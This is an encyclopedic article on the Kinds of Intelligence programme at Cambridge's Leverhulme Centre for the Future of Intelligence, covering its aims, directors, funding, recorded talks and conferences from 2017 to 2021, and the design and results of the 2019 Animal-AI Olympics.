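# The Kinds of Intelligence programme at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and its recorded talks

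## What the programme is, who has run it and what it set out to do

Kinds of Intelligence is a research programme at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Its members, mostly philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, compare the minds of humans, other animals and machines. They also work on a practical problem this comparison raises, how to find out what an AI system can actually do. They have organised lectures and conferences since 2017, and in 2019 they ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that put artificial agents through tests taken from animal research. Most of their recent work is on AI evaluation.

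### The centre

Cambridge announced CFI on 3 December 2015, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The University of Cambridge (2015) said that some researchers expected machines with human-level intelligence within the century, and asked what it would mean for people if such machines then became much more intelligent than humans. Huw Price, a philosopher, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher, were to lead the centre from Cambridge. Its three partner "spokes" were Oxford under Nick Bostrom, Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*).

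The centre opened in October 2016. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, describes the Leverhulme money as core funding for ten years and the research as a set of projects, ten at the time of writing. The centre later sorted its work into five programmes. It lists Kinds of Intelligence alongside programmes on the long-term safety of AI, the stories people tell about it, trust and fairness, and AI in creative work. Those four deal mainly with how people build, imagine and govern AI, while Kinds of Intelligence studies the more basic question of what intelligence is and what forms it can take.

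### The argument for studying many kinds of mind

CFI makes the case for the programme in two paragraphs on its page *Kinds of intelligence*. It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, at about human level or above. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, whereas an AGI could switch between kinds of work, as a capable employee might move from accounts to contracts to customer complaints. CFI observes that computers already outperform people on many tasks, yet it is unclear whether and when AGI will arrive. Part of the difficulty is that intelligence is notoriously hard to define. Without an agreed account of what general intelligence consists of, nobody can say how much of it a given system has.

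AI researchers had already produced definitions of intelligence, some from mathematical logic and the theory of rational choice, others from psychology and neurobiology. The programme set out to develop and criticise these definitions by drawing on biology. Evolution has produced many intelligent creatures, and scientists can study how their brains organise computation, where their abilities came from, how general intelligence relates to the ability to learn from a culture, and whether it correlates with brain size or processing speed. According to CFI, leading AI teams were already using ideas from this research, including CFI's industry partners Google DeepMind and the Californian company Vicarious.

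Much of the evidence comes from comparative cognition, the experimental study of mental abilities across species, using tasks designed to isolate one ability at a time. Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist and later the programme's director, has worked with one such task, which other researchers first developed for birds that hide food. The bird has to remember what it hid, where, and when. A person does the same when remembering that they put fish on the bottom shelf of the fridge on Monday and soup on the top shelf last night. According to *Lucy Cheke*, a speaker profile from a 2021 event of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Cheke adapted the task for people and showed that it could help to detect memory deficits linked to ageing and obesity. The task is typical of the method in that it needs no language, so researchers can use it with jays, children or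 pensioners.

A test designed for animals can also be given to a machine. This idea was especially appealing in the programme's early years because of deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Animal psychologists similarly train their subjects with food, so an agent that learns by reward can be given the same test with little change to the set-up, provided someone builds a simulated version of the apparatus.

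The programme's central ambition is "mapping the space of possible intelligences – biological, artificial, and hybrid". Minds in this space differ along many dimensions, so a crow, a toddler and a language model each have a place and none is simply above another. CFI expects the map to lead to more accurate predictions of AGI and better assessments of its benefits and risks.

Placing a mind on such a map requires knowing its capabilities, but tests measure only performance. Capability is what a system is able to do, and performance is how it scored on a given occasion. A learner who has driven well for months can drive, but may still fail the driving test by stalling twice. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) defines the terms formally, following earlier work by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo. It treats a task *M* as a set of instances *μ*. Long division is a task, and 846 divided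 by 7 is one instance of it. A score covers only the instances tested, while a claim about capability must also hold for untested instances, and preferably for related tasks. In AI, performance and capability can differ widely. Voudouris, in *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, a post based on a presentation by the programme's team, describes systems that answer questions about mathematics and law correctly but fail when a problem differs slightly from familiar ones, including one that captioned a picture of a banana on a plate as a pug.

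It is widely agreed that intelligence is hard to define, and biologists have learned something about its natural forms. But the map rests on an empirical assumption that could turn out false, namely that the dimensions which sort evolved creatures will also sort machines in a useful way. Animals share ancestors, have bodies and need to eat, so their abilities tend to occur together. A monkey that can track a rival through the trees, for example, is unlikely to be confused when the rival passes behind a trunk. A neural network may have the first ability without the second, because it may have learned to track things in a way that never required coping with their disappearance. A test that reveals understanding in a monkey may therefore reveal something else in a program.

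The bet was still reasonable, because tests from the animal laboratory could be useful even if no one ever completed the map. CFI's page mentions a project on exchanging knowledge between biology and AI. The project's description lists abilities in which AI could not compete with even simple organisms: object permanence (knowing that an object still exists when out of sight), intuitive physics, and learning from a single example. Ordinary AI benchmarks of the time mostly did not test for these, so animal tests could reveal weaknesses that the benchmarks missed.

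The last step, from a map of possible minds to a forecast, is weaker. When AGI arrives depends on money, computing power and new algorithms, and a researcher could know exactly which abilities a system lacks without knowing whether the next one will take two years or twenty. The statement of aims doesn't explain how the map would lead to forecasts, or how to tell whether forecasts had improved. The claim about risk is stronger, because someone deciding where to deploy a system needs to know what it is good at and where it fails.

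### Projects and the reading group

Several smaller projects took up parts of this agenda. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who joined CFI in May 2017, led the one on consciousness, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Henry Shevlin*. CFI's *Consciousness and Intelligence* lists the project's questions, which include what consciousness does, why it evolved, and whether it is tied to particular abilities such as episodic memory (memory for events in one's own past), creative insight or emotion. The answers matter for the treatment of animals and of patients in persistent vegetative states, and perhaps for the moral status of future AI. They also matter for the map, because if consciousness comes with certain abilities, a test for those abilities is indirect evidence of consciousness. Otherwise, a machine could score well on every test the programme devised and we still wouldn't know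 whether it was conscious.

Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science, led the project on creative intelligence with a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation introduces the project with critics' objection that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, misses the ability to think creatively. Halina's team planned a multidimensional account of creativity that would let researchers compare animals and machines without making human creativity the standard for both. The foundation's *Creative Intelligence* lists collaborators from Cambridge, Berkeley, Leipzig and the Australian National University, including the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The project applies the programme's larger plan to a single trait, and a hard one, since the foundation itself concedes that the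 notion of creativity "lacks solid conceptual foundations".

CFI's *Atlas of Intelligences* describes a single resource that would collect and synthesise research on intelligence in everything from "humans to hagfish, bacteria to bee colonies, and magpies to machines", so that a psychologist could find and follow what biologists or AI researchers had written. This would be a guide to the literature, which is more modest than the promised map because it need not place any mind relative to another. The white paper *The Atlas of Intelligences*, by Boyle, Cooperrider and colleagues, reports a preliminary study, also funded by Templeton, of the prospects for building such a resource.

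The reading group best shows what members were thinking about from term to term. Shevlin founded it, and it was meeting by autumn 2017. *Kinds of Intelligence Reading Group* (Shevlin, 2018) gives the schedule for early 2018, with weekly meetings in Cambridge and two in London at Imperial. The theme was memory, learning and intelligence, and members read psychologists on episodic and working memory alongside AI researchers on "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. At one London session, members discussed a draft by Matthew Crosby, a researcher at Imperial, on whether progress in AI is progress towards creating things that can suffer.

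By early 2020 the philosopher Ali Boyle was the main convener, and the term was split between comparative cognition and AI. The AI half, listed in CFI's *Kinds of Intelligence Reading Group (Lent 2020)* (2020), includes François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper proposing that AI researchers measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than the skills it already has, as was usual. The comparative cognition half is more surprising because it included doubts about the field whose methods the programme hoped to import. The schedule Shevlin (2020) posted in *Kinds of Intelligence Reading Group (2020)* lists Benjamin Farrar as the guest on 30 January, with a paper entitled "The illusion of science in comparative cognition". The next week's reading concerned the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings in psychology fail when other laboratories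 repeat the experiment. These doubts were relevant to the programme because an unreliable test would remain unreliable when used on a machine.

The group continued after the lockdowns. Boyle and Shevlin (2021) announced fortnightly online meetings for that year's summer term, starting on 12 May with a paper by Hernández-Orallo, who joined the discussion.

### Directors

At least four people from three disciplines have directed the programme. Halina is the first on record. An early page from Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science lists her as programme director alongside nine other members, including Shevlin, Crosby, Cheke, Gopnik, Shanahan (a professor of cognitive robotics who also worked at DeepMind) and Hernández-Orallo, then at the Technical University of Valencia. Halina came to Cambridge in 2014 and, according to CFI's page *Marta Halina*, studies ape gestures and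 whether animals grasp what others see, want or know, which is called "mindreading".

Cheke was the next director. The OECD's 2021 profile describes her as having "recently become director", and its profile for a 2022 event still lists her in the post and mentions her emphasis on the "pattern, rather than sum, of performance". Two children who each get six questions right out of ten may have failed on quite different things, which the total doesn't show. Psychologists who work with animals ordinarily look at the pattern of results, and this approach became central to the programme's work on AI.

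Shevlin took over in April 2023, according to his CV (Shevlin, 2024). CFI's page now lists Shevlin and John Burden as co-directors, and Halina and Cheke as fellows. Burden is a computer scientist with a doctorate from York who develops ways of assessing what AI systems can and cannot do (Centre for Human-Inspired AI, *John Burden*). It is unclear when he became co-director, because Shevlin's CV gives Shevlin's own title as "Programme Director" throughout. One University of Cambridge page still lists Halina as a programme director at CFI, but it is almost certainly out of date.

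The programme's stated aims are almost word for word the same on Halina's early page and on Shevlin and Burden's later one, although its leadership had changed. Halina, a philosopher of animal minds, once led the programme, and Burden, a specialist in AI evaluation, later directed it with Shevlin.

### Status and funding in 2026

The programme was active in 2026, but its leadership was changing. Shevlin joined Google DeepMind in May as a philosopher working on machine consciousness, relations between people and AI, and readiness for AGI. Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, reported in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* that he would keep a part-time post at CFI. According to Shevlin (2026), his directorship ended in June 2026 and he remains CFI's associate director for education. Burden seems the most likely person to have continued leading the programme,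 but public sources do not confirm this. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* list gives four people the title of programme director or co-director without naming their programmes, and Burden is not on the list. Hernández-Orallo, who was certainly working in the programme, is also missing, so Burden's absence proves little.

Hernández-Orallo co-leads its CAPAIBLE Lab (Cambridge Advance Online, *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*). Jonathan Prunty, a psychologist in the programme, designs assessments of how AI and people handle workplace tasks (Cambridge Advance Online, *Dr Jonathan Prunty*). Both contributed to a paper on AI evaluation that *Nature* published that year.

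CFI is now one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which says it opened in November 2023. If CFI's ten years of Leverhulme funding began when it opened in October 2016, they ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the Trust has renewed the grant. Templeton has also sponsored the programme's work on creativity and the Atlas, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored RECOG-AI, a project on measuring AI capabilities that ran from 2021 to 2023. The university is seeking donations for the institute.

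## The recorded talks, conferences and workshops, 2017 to 2021

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist and early member of the programme, gave a public lecture at Trinity College, Cambridge, on 18 May 2017. The abstract, in CFI's *When children are more intelligent than adults are* (2017), describes studies with the surprising result that preschool children can learn abstract principles from data and are better than older children and adults at inferring unusual ones. Suppose a toy lights up only when two particular blocks sit on it together. An adult, who knows that most devices have one switch, may keep looking for a single block that works, while a four-year-old with fewer expectations may find the pair sooner.

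Gopnik compares the pattern to two ways a computer can search for a hypothesis. It can make small improvements to its current best guess, or it can jump to distant possibilities, which wastes effort on bad ideas but sometimes finds a good one that small steps would have missed. On this account, children search more widely than adults, partly because the frontal control that keeps adults focused also discourages exploration. Gopnik hypothesises that a long, protected childhood gives people time to explore before they have to pursue goals of their own.

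The children tested included some in Peru and some in Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families, so the result does not depend on a wealthy upbringing. The evolutionary claim is harder to check, because an experiment can show that four-year-olds make certain inferences better than adults but not that childhood is long for that reason. The title is also broader than the studies support, since the children did better at only one kind of inference. Still, even one such result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that grows with age.

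CFI's page links to a video, and Cambridge's media server has two entries for it: the University of Cambridge's *When and why children are more intelligence [sic] than adults are* (2017) and CFI's *When children are more intelligent than adults* (2017). Gopnik had given a lecture with nearly the same abstract in London a week earlier, according to LSE's *Why Children Learn Better* (2017). Podknife's *Why Children Learn Better* (2017) has an audio recording of the London lecture, almost 88 minutes long.

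### The 2017 symposium

Seven months later, the programme took its questions to AI researchers at "Kinds of intelligence: types, tests and meeting the needs of society", held on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, during NIPS (now NeurIPS), a machine-learning conference that drew about 8,000 people that year. The organisers were José Hernández-Orallo, Matthew Crosby, Zoubin Ghahramani, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Tomaso Poggio, who directed the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT. In the CFI abstract, they complained that AI research had concentrated on specific tasks, chosen because they seemed important in human intelligence, promised practical benefits, were easy to test, or happened to fit research trends.

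The first session dealt with the kinds of intelligence that exist, and its panel asked what AI could learn from behaviour its methods do not usually cover, "and the other way round". The second was about mapping them, and its panel asked how to characterise the landscape of intelligent systems and where human-like intelligence lies in it. The organisers also wanted to know why benchmarks that go beyond specific tasks are so difficult to create. The Animal-AI Olympics was a later attempt at such a benchmark.

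The third session was about what society needs. The speakers were Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who works on privacy and on fairness in automated classification, and David Runciman, a Cambridge political theorist interested in how robots differ from older artificial agents such as corporations. Ghahramani joined them for a panel on whether to prioritise human-like AI or something different. Another question prepared for the panel was whether AI systems should be more task-oriented or ability-oriented. This distinction was later important in the programme's work on testing, where scoring a system on one task differs from estimating an underlying ability that predicts its results on new tasks.

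CFI's schedule lists videos of all six talks and both panels from the first two sessions, with slides for two of the talks. For the third session it lists only Dwork's slides, so the panel that dealt most directly with human-like AI has no listed video. The titles of Dwork's talk ("Fair questions") and Runciman's ("States, corporations, thinking machines") don't establish what they argued.

### The disagreement over human-like AI

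NeurIPS's online entries for the talks give the speakers' biographies instead of abstracts. The best written evidence of the dispute is a news report, MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's "Alien" Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI*, which can be read alongside what the speakers said elsewhere.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, presented the most striking evidence that intelligence need not resemble ours. That week DeepMind had published a paper on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In 24 hours it had become good enough at chess to beat one of the best existing programs. Hassabis said that it played neither like a human nor like a program but "in a third, almost alien, way". It would sacrifice a bishop and a queen for a better position, and in one game it moved its queen into the corner, which was bizarre but turned out to be strong.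 Hassabis speculated that because AlphaZero had taught itself, it had never picked up the usual approach of assigning each piece a value and trying to minimise losses.

The talk that MIT Technology Review places at "an AI conference in California on Thursday" was almost certainly Hassabis's symposium talk, "Learning from first principles", though the article does not name the symposium. 7 December was a Thursday, and the article quotes replies from Gary Marcus and Josh Tenenbaum, the first two speakers in the next session. DeepMind's David Silver also spoke about AlphaZero that day, at a different symposium (Abel, 2017, *NIPS 2017 Notes*).

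AlphaZero shows that a machine can play chess superbly without playing as people do. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because chess has exact rules, an undisputed winner and no limit on practice games. AlphaZero needed far more practice games than a human master does. Hassabis suggested this may be because people also learn by reading about the game and watching others play.

Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a well-known critic of AI hype, replied that a great deal of human knowledge had gone into building AlphaZero, and that human intelligence seems to include innate capabilities, such as an intuitive ability to develop language. If he is right, it is an exaggeration to say the program started from "first principles", and a general learner might need more built into it than DeepMind supposed. At the end of that year, Marcus argued more broadly in *Deep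 Learning* that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI.

Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of human learning at MIT, argued that anyone who wants human-level AI should study human flexibility and creativity. He gave the example of Hassabis's own team, whose intelligence in devising the program he called "almost as impressive as a queen in the corner".

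Tenenbaum had explained the kind of model he favours in a tutorial on the Monday of the same week. According to Abel's notes, he proposed that people carry something like a "game engine in your head", a rough simulator of physical objects and of other people's minds. To predict whether a tower of blocks is stable, the model simulates it many times with slight variations and classifies it as unstable if it usually falls. Other researchers had trained a neural network for a similar task on 200,000 simulated images, and it also worked on real coloured blocks. But the simulator can also make predictions it wasn't specifically prepared for, such as whether more red or yellow blocks will fall if someone bumps the table. Tenenbaum's case for human-like AI rests largely on this ability to reuse one piece of knowledge for many purposes.

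Two other speakers worked on the minds of animals and young children. Lucia Jacobs, a Berkeley biologist, studies how evolution built minds from simpler kinds of learning, beginning with navigation when multicellular life first appeared (background to the talk from Jacobs (2017), *Why the mind evolved*). In a profile on the robotics site Robohub, Jacobs proposes that brains evolved to map space by smell. Gopnik spoke about what AI could take from the way young children learn. Their work suggests that the choice between human-like and alien AI is too narrow, since a squirrel or a three-year-old may be a better model for some abilities than a chess master or an engineer.

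Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research led Project Malmo, which uses the video game Minecraft to develop AI that can interpret complex environments and work with other agents, including people. To collaborate with people, a machine has to make sense of what they are doing, but it need not think as they do.

The speakers disagreed partly because they had different goals. A program can win at chess without imitating people, but in 2017 people were the only working example of something that could pick up almost any job. The case for copying humans has since weakened as a forecast of where progress would come from. Neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data have gone much further than their critics expected, and by late 2026 they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which is close to the work Tenenbaum held up as distinctively human. Marcus can fairly reply that these systems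 also rely on external tools and search. They also learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they are a good deal less alien than AlphaZero.

TWIML, a machine-learning podcast, interviewed two of the organisers at the conference. *Philosophy of Intelligence with Matthew Crosby* covers predictive processing, the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. On this theory, perception is a "controlled hallucination", mostly guesswork corrected by sensory input. The other interview, with Hernández-Orallo, came out on 10 May 2018, and TWIML summarises it under the symposium's three themes: types of intelligence, ways of measuring them, and which research would most benefit society.

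### Boden and Dennett

CFI began an annual lecture named after Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. Boden gave the first one, "The Future of Intelligence: What matters?", at the Cambridge Union on 5 June 2018. Cambridge's media server has a video. CFI's page there, *The Margaret Boden Lectures* (2018), lists the occasion but has no abstract.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the second Margaret Boden Lecture, "Smart Machines and a Reverse Turing test", on 18 June 2019 in Cambridge's Babbage Lecture Theatre. According to the abstract in CFI's *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2019* (2019), Dennett asked whether the goal of AI is to create smart machines or artificial colleagues. He thought Alan Turing's original description of the imitation game, now called the Turing test, had hidden several sources of confusion about the difference. He wanted policies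 that keep "bright lines between tools, tool-makers, and tool-users". The abstract does not explain the reverse Turing test in the title. CFI's page links to a video.

On the same day, Henry Shevlin interviewed Dennett for CFI's podcast. The 34-minute recording is available to download (CFI, *CFI Podcast*, 2020). Shevlin also published a transcript, *Interview with Daniel Dennett* (2019), which makes this the best documented of the programme's talks.

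Much of the conversation concerns what Dennett called competence without comprehension. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest so that it will get all the food, but the chick doesn't know this reason. Dennett called such reasons "free floating rationales" and found them everywhere in nature, down to the proteins that move things around inside cells. He thought that skill often comes before understanding, even in humans, though people tend to assume the reverse. He gave the example of children, who need to be fluent in arithmetic before they can understand mathematics.

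Shevlin objected that this seemed to put a cuckoo on the same level as a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, when the bird at least has to recognise things in its surroundings. Dennett partly agreed. He said the cuckoo had "some behavioural understanding", although it can't explain anything, and that comprehension is itself the product of many layers of competence. His own earlier scheme distinguished Skinnerian creatures, which learn by trial and error, from Popperian ones, which can first try out an action in their heads. He now said that there are thresholds between such types of mind but always "lots of intermediate cases". On this view, the programme's map of possible minds would need to show gradual differences more than sharp boundaries.

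Dennett applied the same ideas to AI. He admitted that the success of deep learning had left him "pretty much gobsmacked", but he described the new networks as "fabrics" with amazing properties, not as agents or architectures. He thought someone might make an agent from them by finding out how to pile the pieces up and get them to reflect on each other. He said that Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, would need vastly more work before anyone could have a real conversation with it, and that Watson was to genuine AGI roughly as an abacus is to Watson. He considered AGI and conscious robots possible, but "not on the near horizon". He argued that people should prevent AGI in any case, and his motto was "Smart tools, not artificial colleagues".

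Dennett gave no date, but seven years later the forecast looks badly wrong. By late 2026 AI systems can talk fluently about almost anything. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous conjectures in mathematics. Dennett treated conversation as a remote goal, but it arrived with ChatGPT three and a half years after the interview. He counted only a conscious agent as a genuine AGI, and nobody has shown that any current system is conscious. But in the same interview he predicted that people would stop thinking of consciousness as one thing that is either present or absent. If he was right about that, consciousness can't clearly separate a genuine AGI from current systems.

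His remark about fabrics has held up better. Developers have since done much of what he described by turning networks into agents that use tools, work in teams and check their own results. The idea of competence without comprehension is also still relevant as a warning that a system can succeed at a task without understanding it. But it is a poor reason to dismiss AI altogether, because Dennett thought comprehension was made of competences, and machines have gained many of them since 2019.

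CFI's podcast series also includes a conversation between Marta Halina and Nicky Clayton, a Cambridge professor of comparative cognition. CFI has published the recording without a summary.

### Conferences and online workshops

Both Boden Lectures accompanied a conference. Boden's lecture opened the first day of Varieties of Mind in June 2018, which Halina, Shevlin and Karina Vold convened. Full tickets sold out, according to CFI's *Varieties of Mind Conference*. The conference's questions included how to assess intelligence in non-human systems and whether minds radically different from ours could be conscious. There were also two public debates. CFI's *This House believes we cannot understand non-human minds* (2018) lists Kanta Dihal and Jack Lyons as proposing the first motion and Sarah Darwin and Charles Pigott as opposing it. The second motion was that there is nothing special about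 human intelligence.

Dennett spoke on the eve of the 2019 conference, Machine Minds. CFI's *Kinds of Intelligence 2.0* (2018) gives one day each to artificial consciousness, generality in animals and AI, and the use of AI to extend human intelligence. One question on the second day was whether machines need the common-sense knowledge that animals have, which the programme was about to test in the Animal-AI Olympics.

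A third conference, Cognitive Science Beyond the Human, was due in June 2020. CFI's *Kinds of Intelligence 3* (2020) announced that it was postponed to the summer of 2021 because of COVID-19 and that the invited speakers would be asked again. It did not take place in 2021 either. Shevlin and Boyle's *Kinds of Intelligence Workshop 1* (2021) instead announced a series of free workshops on Zoom "in lieu of our usual conference". Seven of the twelve speakers confirmed for 2020 appear in the programmes of the first two workshops.

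| Event | Date and place | Announced speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Varieties of Mind | 5–8 June 2018, Cambridge Union | Margaret Boden, Nicky Clayton, Susan Schneider, Murray Shanahan, Peter Godfrey-Smith (keynotes) |
| Kinds of Intelligence 2: Machine Minds | 19–21 June 2019, Cambridge | Thomas Metzinger, Claire Sergent, Eva Jablonka, Anders Sandberg, Brian Cantwell Smith, Tamar Makin |
| Kinds of Intelligence 3 | Planned for 22–25 June 2020, Murray Edwards College | Postponed, then replaced by the workshops |
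| Workshop 1 | 24–25 June 2021, online | Carl Craver and Alison Gopnik (keynotes), Zanna Clay, John Danaher, Julia Haas, David Barack, Simon Brown, Robyn Waller and Russell Waller |
| Workshop 2 | 23–24 September 2021, online | Eric Schwitzgebel and Mateja Jamnik (keynotes), Richard Moore, Diana Maynard, Stephen Neale, Mahi Hardalupas, David Gamez, Charles Rathkopf |
| Workshop 3 | 25–26 November 2021, online | Andrea Luppi, Heather Browning, Kozzy Voudouris, Amalia Bastos, Davide Serpico, Adrian Currie, Nick Shea |

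The September programme, *Kinds of Intelligence 2* (Shevlin and Boyle, 2021), has a session on communication, with topics ranging from great apes to hate speech, and a keynote by Schwitzgebel on cases in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a creature has experiences. CFI (2021) announced the November workshop as the third in the series.

No recordings of the three workshops seem to be public. Gopnik's keynote, "Three ages and three intelligences: explore, exploit, care", is the easiest to reconstruct, because she later lectured in Oxford under almost the same title. According to the abstract of that lecture, in the University of Oxford's *Three ages and three intelligences*, there are several forms of intelligence, and they trade off against each other. Adults are good at pursuing goals and resources, children are good at exploring, and old age has a third kind of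 thinking. A filmed version of the argument, UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking*, adds that there is no single, all-purpose intelligence. This goes further than the 2017 lecture, which claimed only that children were better than adults at one kind of inference.

### Press coverage and audiences

Only Hassabis's talk attracted much press attention. The Kurzweil Library's *AlphaZero’s ‘alien’ superhuman-level program masters chess in 24 hours* quoted MIT Technology Review's account within days, and Dockrill (2017), in an article carried by the World Economic Forum, credited AlphaZero with an "almost alien mindset". These articles were about DeepMind's program, so they are weak evidence that the symposium's wider questions reached the public. Interest among attendees was broader. Brewer (2018), in *NIPS 2017 CBMM Review*, reports that Gopnik spoke to a full house, although Brewer was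 writing for the MIT centre that co-organised the event.

The recordings had very few views on Cambridge's media server. In November 2024, CFI's page there showed 196 views for the Dennett podcast, 62 for Boden's lecture and 41 for the Clayton podcast. Boden's had risen to 68 by February 2025. Both entries for Gopnik's lecture and the only other talk listed from the same collection showed zero views, which after seven years seems more likely to reflect a fault or restricted access than a lack of interest.

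These figures also leave out everyone who watched or listened elsewhere. The Dennett interview was on SoundCloud and Spotify by October 2019, three months before it reached the server. The server's list does not include the video of Dennett's lecture.

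## The Animal-AI Olympics and what came of it, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the programme applied its ideas about testing in a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. The organisers built a small simulated arena, recreated experiments from animal laboratories inside it, and invited teams to train agents for tests they had not seen. Crosby, Shanahan, Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and Halina worked on the project with Benjamin Beyret of Imperial. Researchers have since used the arena to test children, newer learning agents and language models.

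### Why animal experiments

The best-known AI systems of the time had learned games such as Go and StarCraft. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) objected that researchers usually tested such agents on problems very like those in their training, so a high score didn't necessarily show any understanding. In their example, an agent trained on mazes laid out as a two-by-two grid solved 99% of mazes of that type, but only 78% of three-by-three grids, 55% of mazes with scrambled walls and 41% of circular mazes. A second agent, trained only among randomly placed walls, solved just 64% of the two-by-two mazes but 39% of the circular ones, almost as many as the first, which suggests that most of the first agent's advantage came from familiarity with one kind of maze.

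Animal psychologists have the same difficulty, since a rat that finds food in a maze may be following a smell. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual precautions. Experimenters remove cues that would let the animal succeed without the ability in question. They test one ability with several set-ups, in case the animal has learned a sequence of movements that happens to work. They also commonly record only the animal's first encounter with a new apparatus. The competition similarly kept its tests secret and gave the agents no practice on them. Entrants could submit an agent to a private server during the competition, but they learned only how many tests it had passed.

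Shanahan, Crosby, Beyret and Cheke gave a broader reason in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020). They argued that human common sense depends on a basic understanding of objects, space and causes, which many other animals share. For example, a dog that watches a ball roll under a sofa will look for it there. Psychologists already had a century's worth of tests for these abilities.

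This was a convincing account of what many AI systems lacked in 2020, but it is less convincing as a guide to the order in which machines must acquire abilities. Language models have since learned to write software and prove theorems without first mastering the tasks that animals solve, so building artificial intelligence need not start with the abilities that underlie human intelligence.

### The arena and the pass rule

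The arena is a fenced square, 40 units across, and the agent in the 2019 version is a ball one unit wide. It receives a colour picture from its viewpoint and a reading of its speed. At each step it can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, do both at once, or do nothing. It can't jump or grip anything, but it can climb ramps and push boxes. Experimenters build their apparatus from walls, tunnels, ramps and boxes, some of them transparent. They can also turn off the lights, which replaces the agent's picture with a black one.

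Green and yellow balls serve as food. Eating a green ball ends the test, but the agent can usually keep collecting after eating a yellow one. Red balls and red patches of floor end the test with a penalty, and orange patches deduct points for as long as the agent stays on them. The agent also loses 1/*T* of a point at each step in a test of *T* steps, so one that takes 100 of its 250 steps to reach a ball worth one point finishes with 0.6. An agent passes if its total is above a threshold, which the organisers generally set so that an agent had to collect as much food as possible within the time limit.

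Animals come to a test already able to move around and recognise objects, and already motivated by food. An artificial agent may lack all of this, so it may fail a memory test for reasons unrelated to memory. The organisers tried to reduce this problem by giving entrants a "playground" where agents could get used to all the objects, and by including many introductory tests of basic skills.

The detour test shows how the design was meant to work. The experimenter puts food behind a barrier, or inside a transparent tube with openings at the sides, so the agent has to move away from the food or go around an obstacle to reach it. As a baseline, the organisers wrote a simple program that compares the colours in the left and right halves of the picture and steers towards food and away from danger. It heads straight for the food it sees, and it failed all 45 variants of the detour test but passed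 72.5% of the Y-mazes, where the agent chooses between two visible arms. Passing the detour test is therefore evidence that an agent is doing more than chasing food, which passing a Y-maze often isn't. An agent might still complete a detour through a habit of sliding along walls, which is one reason to use many variants.

### The results of 2019

Sixty teams worked for four months on agents for 300 tasks, each with three slightly different variations, for a total of 900 tests. The organisers had told entrants about ten categories of task, but Crosby and colleagues sort the tests into twelve in their analysis. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in the 2019 competition. The means cover only entries that beat the baseline program overall, so they overstate how well the field did as a whole.

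| Category | Baseline program | Best entry | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 56.7 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| Y-mazes | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
| Spatial elimination | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Numerosity | 41.1 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
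| Tool use | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Weak generalisation | 26.7 | 54.4 | 35.0 |
| Internal models | 28.9 | 57.8 | 40.5 |

The 88.4% on Y-mazes is less impressive than it looks because the baseline also did well. The 25.6% on object permanence is low for an ability that chicks show in the laboratory at a few days old. But the baseline passed none of those tests, so at least some agents had learned to do more than head for visible food.

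The mean score on support and gravity, which involve food that falls or rests on other objects, was ten points below the baseline. The organisers saw that many agents failed to recognise food in the top half of their view. These agents had probably trained mainly with food on the ground and never learned that a ball higher up was also food. Many agents failed before they needed to reason about falling objects, which the category was meant to test.

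Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr. It learned by proximal policy optimisation, a standard form of reinforcement learning that changes an agent's behaviour in small steps. Its image-processing network was connected to a network with a memory. Makoviichuk designed training arenas by hand, trained the agent, watched how it behaved on a private set of tests, then adjusted the arenas, the algorithm and the rewards. One adjustment was a small bonus for upward movement, which made the agent seek ramps.

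The bonus helped with some problems, but as a side effect, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp in a later study instead of looking for hidden food.

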